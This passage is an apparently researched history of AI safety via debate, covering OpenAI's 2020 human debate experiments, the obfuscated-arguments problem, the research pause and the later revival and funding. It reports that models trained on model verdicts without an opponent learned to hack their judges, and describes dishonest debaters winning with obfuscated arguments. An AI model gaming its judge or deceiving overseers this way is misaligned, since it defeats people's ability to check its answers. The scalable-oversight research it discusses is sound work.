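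In the New York study, judges were right 74% of the time with one method and 84% with the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 256 sessions of each method, or more than 500 hours of judging if each session takes an hour. The study had 154 debates and 96 consultancies. If researchers instead ran only 20 long, hard debates and the judge got all of them right, the result would rule out mediocre performance, because a method that is right 75% of the time would do this only about once in 300 attempts. It would not prove that the method beats the 90% target, because a method that is right exactly 90% of the time would get all 20 right about once in eight attempts.

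Irving replied that getting the design right was key to learning from more experiments with people. A few weeks earlier, he had told Pfau that Barnes's experiments differed from some of the later ones in their high standard for efficacy. Barnes, who was now asking for a higher standard, had set the original one, and Irving had hired her to run those experiments. Their views are therefore not independent, but both knew the work from before and after the gap.

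OpenAI's debates found a problem that no later experiment has detected, but the team published no accuracies, so outsiders could not measure whether a change in the rules had helped. The baseline experiments gave other groups numbers to reproduce and dispute. They also meant that debate could be worth pursuing before it was reliable, because it only had to beat a baseline rather than reach the 90% target. This lower standard did not guarantee a positive result, since the 2022 experiments also tested only for a gain over a baseline and did not find one.

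### Researchers and funders

Irving is the clearest link between the 2018 work and the present. In *Why I joined AISI*, he recalls leading the Reflection Team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. In 2022, when little new work on debate was appearing, DeepMind advertised jobs on that team, describing its recent safety papers as steps towards debate and mentioning cross-examination, the technique from OpenAI's debates between people. DeepMind produced the 2023 theory of doubly-efficient debate, with Irving as a co-author. Its first author, Jonah Brown-Cohen, was still at Google DeepMind in 2026, where he and Kenton presented the experiment on training by debate.

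Bowman connected the work at New York University and Anthropic to the 2018 paper. He worked with both and traced his agenda to that paper. In its update, Anthropic thanked Irving, Askell and Jan Leike, who was then at OpenAI, for help or feedback. OpenAI announced a Superalignment team in July 2023, with Leike as one of its two leaders, and offered $10 million in outside grants that December. The team broke up in May 2024. None of the main debate experiments after 2022 came from OpenAI, and it is hard to trace any of them to its grants.

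Google DeepMind reported that its safety teams grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to the time of the report. This nearly doubled the staff, to between 30 and 50 people depending on who is counted, though most of them did not work on debate.

Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and joined what is now the UK AI Security Institute in April 2024. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he thought he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy, because he believed most of the work he cared about had to happen inside an AI company. He now calls that "a bad take". He began with safety cases, and by 2025 the institute had a new alignment team, which announced in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that it aimed to scale up debate research dramatically. Pfau explained the method in a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. The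 team would break a safety case down into the assumptions it depends on and turn those into precise theorems or clean tests that many researchers could work on in parallel.

That plan needed other researchers, and the institute began to pay for them:

- **July 2025.** The institute launches the Alignment Project with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the whole of 2024.
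- **The first grants.** UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts total funding at £27 million after new partners joined. The money covers alignment in general.
- **2026.** Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit that had already worked with the institute, sets up an alignment team of eight. It had asked the Alignment Project for money to hire researchers who would collaborate with the institute's own team. Once it had that money, it applied to Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy now calls itself, for more computing power.

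In *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*, Draganov and Robertson (2026) describe how Arcadia's team began and disclose that Robertson was about to join Coefficient Giving full time. The circle is small, and the same people often do the research, advise on it and fund it.

In June 2026 Irving, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts of the institute founded a non-profit called Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Debate is one method, alongside amplification, in one of its research areas, and the founders say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is outright and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving decided on the grant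 six weeks after the first conversation, and describes it in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* as its largest AI safety grant.

This money did not bring debate back, because the New York debates, the first debates between models and the first theory papers all came out before the Alignment Project existed, and most of the money arrived after them. It mattered for later work because training by debate, or even imitating it, uses a lot of computing. At about $500 a problem, Arcadia's 28 main problems would have cost around $14,000 in calls to the debating model alone, before any repetition with other models.

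Irving was working towards debate throughout the quiet period, so continuity of people does not explain the timing of the revival either. It does explain why the terms, the worries about obfuscated arguments and the proposed remedies stayed the same. By 2026 the work no longer depended on the people who had worked on debate at OpenAI. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied when a critic helps a weaker judge, Guan and Hou tried to train models on prover–estimator debate, and none of them had been in that group.

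### Judges that models learn to fool

In 2018 researchers proposed debate because they expected that people would one day be unable to check the answers of superhuman systems. By 2026 developers had a more immediate problem, because they were training models on the verdicts of other models. In every setup that Kenton and colleagues tried, a model trained this way without an opponent learned to hack its judge.

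Irving told Reed he believed that the leading developers had been training models against models' own critiques since OpenAI's o1, though he had not worked inside a company in that period. He said this works on tasks that are somewhat hard to verify but eventually breaks down. He compared the failure to a Go program that trains only to beat an opponent of fixed strength and soon picks up habits that work against that opponent but lose badly to a strong one. Irving, once a first-dan amateur, said that his own play got worse when he faced too many weak opponents. Debate provides a natural remedy because the opponent improves during training.

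Researchers first trained models by debate for a different reason, to find out whether better debaters lead to better verdicts. Anthropic did this in 2023, and New York University did so in 2024 for *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The worry about fooled judges changed what researchers measured. Arcadia Alignment says it cares about how often the proposer is right after optimisation, not how often the judge is, and Google DeepMind measured the same thing. This returned the experiments to the 2018 proposal's purpose of training a system to give true answers.

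Training on model verdicts also changed the standard for debate. If developers are going to do it anyway, debate only has to beat a judge without an opponent at a reasonable cost. Pfau made a similar point in the 2025 discussion. He thought experience with current models already gave good reason to expect that training on checkable tasks would carry over usefully to vaguer ones. In that case, debate's practical value would depend on how much it costs to make the carry-over more reliable. Irving trusts such carry-over less, so he sees a stronger case for debate than this argument alone makes.

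The 2026 experiments on training by debate, and Arcadia's imitation of training, still used tasks with known answers. Arcadia reasoned that debate is very unlikely to help with vague tasks if it cannot help with these. Kenton and colleagues suggest training small models on tasks without clear answers and using a much stronger model, which takes no part in the training, as a substitute for known answers.

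### What each kind of work needed

Debates between people needed a good dataset, a few dozen people willing to practise for months, and researchers who thought a gain over a baseline was worth reporting. They did not need models that could argue, although Bowman's group used people largely as a substitute for models. A similar experiment would have been possible in 2019.

Debates between models that had not been trained to debate only became possible with the models of 2023 and 2024. Researchers also needed questions with known answers so that they could score the judges. Most of the early encouraging results came from tasks with a text hidden from the judge, although the experiments could be run without one.

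Training by debate required capable models, a great deal of computing, and known answers to measure progress, though the 2026 methods did not train on those answers. The work would not have taken its 2026 form without the problem of fooled judges, but training by debate did not otherwise depend on that problem.

The **theory** did not depend on the new models, tasks or baselines. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* draws on a much older branch of complexity theory, and prover–estimator debate answers a problem that Barnes and Christiano stated in December 2020. This work needed that statement of the problem and a few theorists with time to work on it, and nothing else on the list explains why it began in 2023 rather than 2021.

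Theoretical work may come to depend on AI models. Irving told Reed that theory is easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof, which gives models a reliable reward when they search for one. Resolution is built partly on the bet that models can automate theory. Its founders also want to combine the theory of debate with research on how networks learn, because safe equilibria are useless if training cannot reach them.

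## Was setting debate aside premature?

Barnes and Christiano stopped working on debate around the start of 2021, and for about a year nobody picked up their experiments. Calling this premature means claiming that the evidence did not justify stopping, that researchers could have done useful work with the means they had, and that the gap did some harm. The first two claims depend on what people knew in early 2021. Later events can show what harm the gap did and whether debate was worth the effort, but they can't make the decision unreasonable.

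Two researchers chose how to spend their own time, and a person can have good reasons to leave a problem that someone else should take up. Whether the field should have done so little work on debate is a separate question.

### The case for stopping

In early 2020, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that they planned to end their work with either a positive or a negative result. A positive result would be a set of debate rules that kept working against the hardest questions and the most devious dishonest strategies anyone could find. A negative result would ideally be a clearly stated problem that showed why debate could not work, at least for some classes of question, but they would also accept a single question with a dishonest strategy that reliably won. They thought a negative result would be useful because it would warn developers that people may misjudge the answers of superhuman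 systems.

By December 2020 the researchers had a clear statement of the problem, a recipe for building obfuscated arguments and an explanation from complexity theory. Stopping then followed the plan.

Setting debate aside also fitted the two researchers' main reason for studying it, which was to learn about amplification. Further debates were unlikely to teach them much more about the weakness that debate and amplification shared, whereas imitative generalisation was a new approach.

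Barnes's team also had negative results it had not published. These came out in April 2022, when *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) announced the first of the New York reading experiments. In the comments, Barnes posted notes from the team's debates about a short story, and wrote that they had concluded "we don't expect debate to work robustly in these cases". Many of the disputes were about whether a passage implied something it did not state. Readers get such impressions from style, word choice and their general sense of what stories mean, and often can't tell which words were responsible, so an honest debater can have the right answer but no way to argue for it.

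Barnes described a second difficulty, which arises when evidence is spread thinly over many quotations. Suppose ten quotations each make an answer 1.3 times as likely relative to its rival, and the judge starts at 50%. If the quotations are independent, they multiply the odds by about 14 and bring the judge to 93%. If all ten repeat the same hint, the judge should stop at 57%. The honest debater therefore has to estimate and defend both how strong each quotation is and whether the quotations are independent. A debate that narrows to one quotation settles very little, because each quotation is only weak evidence.

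In experiments from 2022 and 2023, short written debates between people did not help judges, and debates between copies of GPT-4 did no better than consultancy. These results can't justify the earlier decision to set debate aside, but they suggest that another year or two of work would have produced similar findings. Work on debate also did not stop completely, since Irving continued it at DeepMind.

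### The case for carrying on

The evidence in early 2021 was thinner than the decision to set debate aside suggests. Barnes and Christiano had called obfuscated arguments a possible "quantitative limitation". Debate could still verify many arguments that a person could not check alone, and the size of the loss depends on how often obfuscation works. Nobody had counted how often a capable opponent failed to find the flaw, or how often a judge mistook an obfuscated argument for an honest one. The team's own standard required a strategy to win reliably, but they had not published any measurement of reliability.

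The choice of questions also makes the result hard to generalise. The OpenAI team was looking for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", which is a sensible way to find a weakness but reveals little about how common it is. The fact that people could build obfuscated arguments for a handful of confusing physics problems is weak evidence that they could do the same for contracts or computer code.

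Barnes listed two tasks that remained, the test of whether people can recognise obfuscated arguments and the unfinished proofs about debaters with limited computation. She told Filan she had more or less given up on the proofs, and that someone with a suitable background might do them "much more nicely". Neither task needed a better language model than the ones available in 2021.

The December 2020 post is weaker evidence that debate was set aside prematurely than it seems. Barnes and Christiano wrote there that experiments with models or theoretical research would be more useful than further experiments with people. But that sentence directly follows their description of learning the prior, the early name for imitative generalisation, and most naturally refers to that project, not to debate. Barnes's remarks on the podcast a few months later are better evidence that there was still useful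 work to do on debate itself.

### People, theory and models

The answer differs for the three kinds of work on debate.

| Kind of work | Did the evidence justify stopping? | Could it have continued in 2021? | Cost of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with people | Only in part | Yes | Moderate |
| Theory | No | Yes | Probably the largest |
| Experiments with models | Yes, for the time being | Barely | Small |

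The OpenAI team had good reason to end its experiments with people, because the quick cycle of debating, finding a flaw and changing the rules had served its purpose. But the careful measurement that should have followed never happened. Had it been done, New York's positive result of 2023 could have arrived about two years earlier. The delay mattered little, because models could not yet argue well enough for anyone to use the result.

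The failure to measure obfuscation did more harm. In a comment on the prover–estimator summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Irving wrote that later experiments had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation, "which then results in insufficient empirical work getting into the details". In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute still hoped to build datasets that would show how common the problem is.

Theory is the clearest case of work that stopped too early, or more exactly did not start. By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano had explained why it mattered that the 2018 theory gave debaters unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* replaced that assumption in 2023. The paper opens with the arrival of powerful pre-trained AI systems, so new models may have influenced its timing, but its proofs don't use any. Prover–estimator debate, the first protocol aimed directly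 at obfuscated arguments, came four and a half years after the problem was described.

Theorists still have work to do on debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) returns to problems that debaters solve by splitting them into smaller ones. A fixed procedure checks each split, and a debater who proposes an invalid one loses at once. If each problem splits into four, ten rounds of splitting produce 4¹⁰ final sub-problems, a little over a million. A person can't realistically judge each one, so a good protocol has to skip nearly all of them. Barnes and Christiano had shown that it is dangerous to let the debaters choose which ones to skip when neither knows where the error is.

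How much the delay matters depends partly on how much time is left. Irving told Reed in June 2026 that he thought superintelligence would most likely arrive within two or three years, though he hoped for longer. On that forecast, a two-year gap is about as long as the time remaining. He also said that alignment theory might need only fairly shallow mathematics, and that a good definition could bring progress within six months or a year. If so, an early start would have taken little effort. But the theory still has not solved the problem, and two more years might have brought only more partial answers.

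**Experiments with models.** Researchers could have trained models to debate in early 2021, and Barnes discussed fine-tuning something like GPT-3 to do so, but they would probably have learned little. More than a year later, Bowman's group still paid people to write the arguments because it thought the models' limits on long texts would make its results less informative. Google DeepMind's main finding would have been even harder to obtain. Kenton and colleagues report that the chief benefit of debate appears over the course of training. Debates between people can't show this because nobody trains the debaters over thousands of rounds, so the failures of human debates in 2020 and 2022 are weak evidence about it either way.

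### What the participants said later

None of the researchers quoted here has called the pause a mistake, but several of their remarks bear on it.

Christiano replied to Bowman's post in April 2022, a little over a year after he had moved on from debate. He wrote that he did "strongly suspect that multi-turn debates could handle these questions", and that a failure would change quite a lot about his view of debate, and perhaps of human reasoning. The 2023 experiment largely confirmed his suspicion. His reason for moving on was evidently not that he thought debate useless for ordinary questions. He also thought that debate research had too few tasks that required sophisticated protocols, and regretted that people seldom publish early or negative results.

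Bowman described his null result as a "very slight update" towards the view that debate is hard to use. After the second experiment also failed, he wrote that his group was "still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task". He had accepted that debate would reach the wrong conclusion on some questions that matter. He wanted to know how large the areas where it worked were, and whether it failed gracefully, with every outcome either correct or a draw. These questions are more useful than whether debate works, and the December 2020 finding could have led to them directly.

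In July 2022 Irving told Filan that "it's still kind of early days". Four years later he told Reed that in the OpenAI experiments Barnes found and fixed one flaw after another, until "they found this flaw and they stuck on that one". He added, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He also said he "didn't fully understand" obfuscated arguments "until a couple of years ago". Irving had co-invented debate and commented on drafts of the December 2020 post. If he did not fully understand the finding until about 2024, the field had not absorbed it in 2021.

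Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiment, said in his 2024 talk that once models are strong enough for it to matter, "we really should be using debate for hard tasks", though he acknowledged that his evidence came from a single domain.

Barnes wrote in 2025 that she was excited about more empirical work on making debate protocols work in practice. She was "a bit less excited about pure theory work" but thought a mixture of theory and experiment could help. Her view is a reason for caution about the verdict on theory, because she knows the problem as well as anyone.

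### Whether the revival vindicates debate

The results since 2023 do not prove that the OpenAI team gave up on a method that works, because nearly all the debates that helped were short and none of the main experiments used recursion. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and at Google DeepMind a rebuttal mattered only when the judge was very weak. These results mostly support showing the judge a solution and one objection, which is only one step beyond having a person score the answer.

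A competition mathematics solution is short enough for the critic to read in full, which leaves little room for obfuscation. Barnes had accepted in 2020 that debate works on arguments of that length, so the recent successes neither refute the December 2020 finding nor solve the problem it describes.

They do show that debate's usefulness on problems with small or robust arguments was worth more than it seemed. Barnes and Christiano had concentrated on the important decisions that no such argument can justify. But training on model verdicts went wrong even on problems whose solutions fit on a page, and a single critic helped there. Few people in early 2021 could have foreseen this, so it is better evidence about the value of debate than about the quality of the decision to set it aside.

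Short debates may not keep helping as the systems under supervision improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, the detection of back doors in code, and a war game. Debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in skill between supervisor and system, but the rate fell for all four games as the supervised system became stronger. Once a system's reasons no longer fit into a text that its opponent can check, developers will need recursion or a substitute for it, and will face the problem that stopped the OpenAI team.

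### A cheap way to keep the question open

Research on debate could have continued in 2021 without Barnes and Christiano. OpenAI had a website for running debates, a screening test for judges, debaters with months of practice and a method for constructing obfuscated arguments. The research still needed a modest experiment of the kind Barnes had asked for.

It might have gone like this:

1. Practised debaters write 60 long arguments about physics questions. Half are honest arguments for the right answer, and half are obfuscated arguments for a wrong one.
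2. A second debater, equally skilled, gets two hours to look for a flaw in each argument.
3. A judge reads the argument and the second debater's comments, and decides whether the argument is sound.

A judge who is guessing will be right half the time. If judges are right 70% of the time, 60 independent judgements give a better than 80% chance of telling them apart from guessers. OpenAI offered its honest debaters $30 an hour in 2020. If everyone is paid that rate, and each argument takes four hours to write, two to search and one to judge, the experiment takes 420 hours and costs $12,600. The real cost would have been higher, because good questions were scarce and somebody had to run the experiment. Using several arguments about the same question would also have made the judgements less independent.

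Each outcome would have been informative. If the second debaters usually found the flaw, obfuscated arguments would be harder to build than Barnes and Christiano feared. If they failed but the judges recognised the dishonest arguments, researchers could have looked for what the judges had noticed and written it into the rules. If both failed, the evidence that the problem was real would have been much stronger. Barnes's doubt about reassuring results from people is a reason to treat them as provisional, but it would not have made a discouraging result less valuable.

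Publishing the existing material would have taken even less work. Under the December 2020 post, one reader asked whether the team would release its questions, arguments and counter-claims for others to use, and got no answer there. Other readers reported that documents linked from the post were private or no longer opened. Barnes's notes on the story debates appeared in the New York group's post only after the group had finished its first experiment. If the notes had been public a year earlier, the group would have known that subtext and thinly spread evidence cause trouble, and might have tried longer debates first.

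A small grant to a complexity theorist would have been enough to finish or correct the proofs that Barnes had left. The mathematics could have been done before 2025, by which time the UK AI Security Institute was offering academics and non-profits up to £200,000 for alignment research.

Researchers could have kept a fixed set of questions and had new language models debate them, perhaps twice a year. The early results would have been dull, with models repeating themselves and ignoring objections. But each round would have taken only a few days, and the results would have shown when debates between models became worth studying. Researchers instead learned this by starting projects and seeing them fail.

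All this needed one organiser who knew the 2020 rules well. By the end of April 2021, the three people who knew them best, Barnes, Christiano and Irving, each worked for a different organisation.
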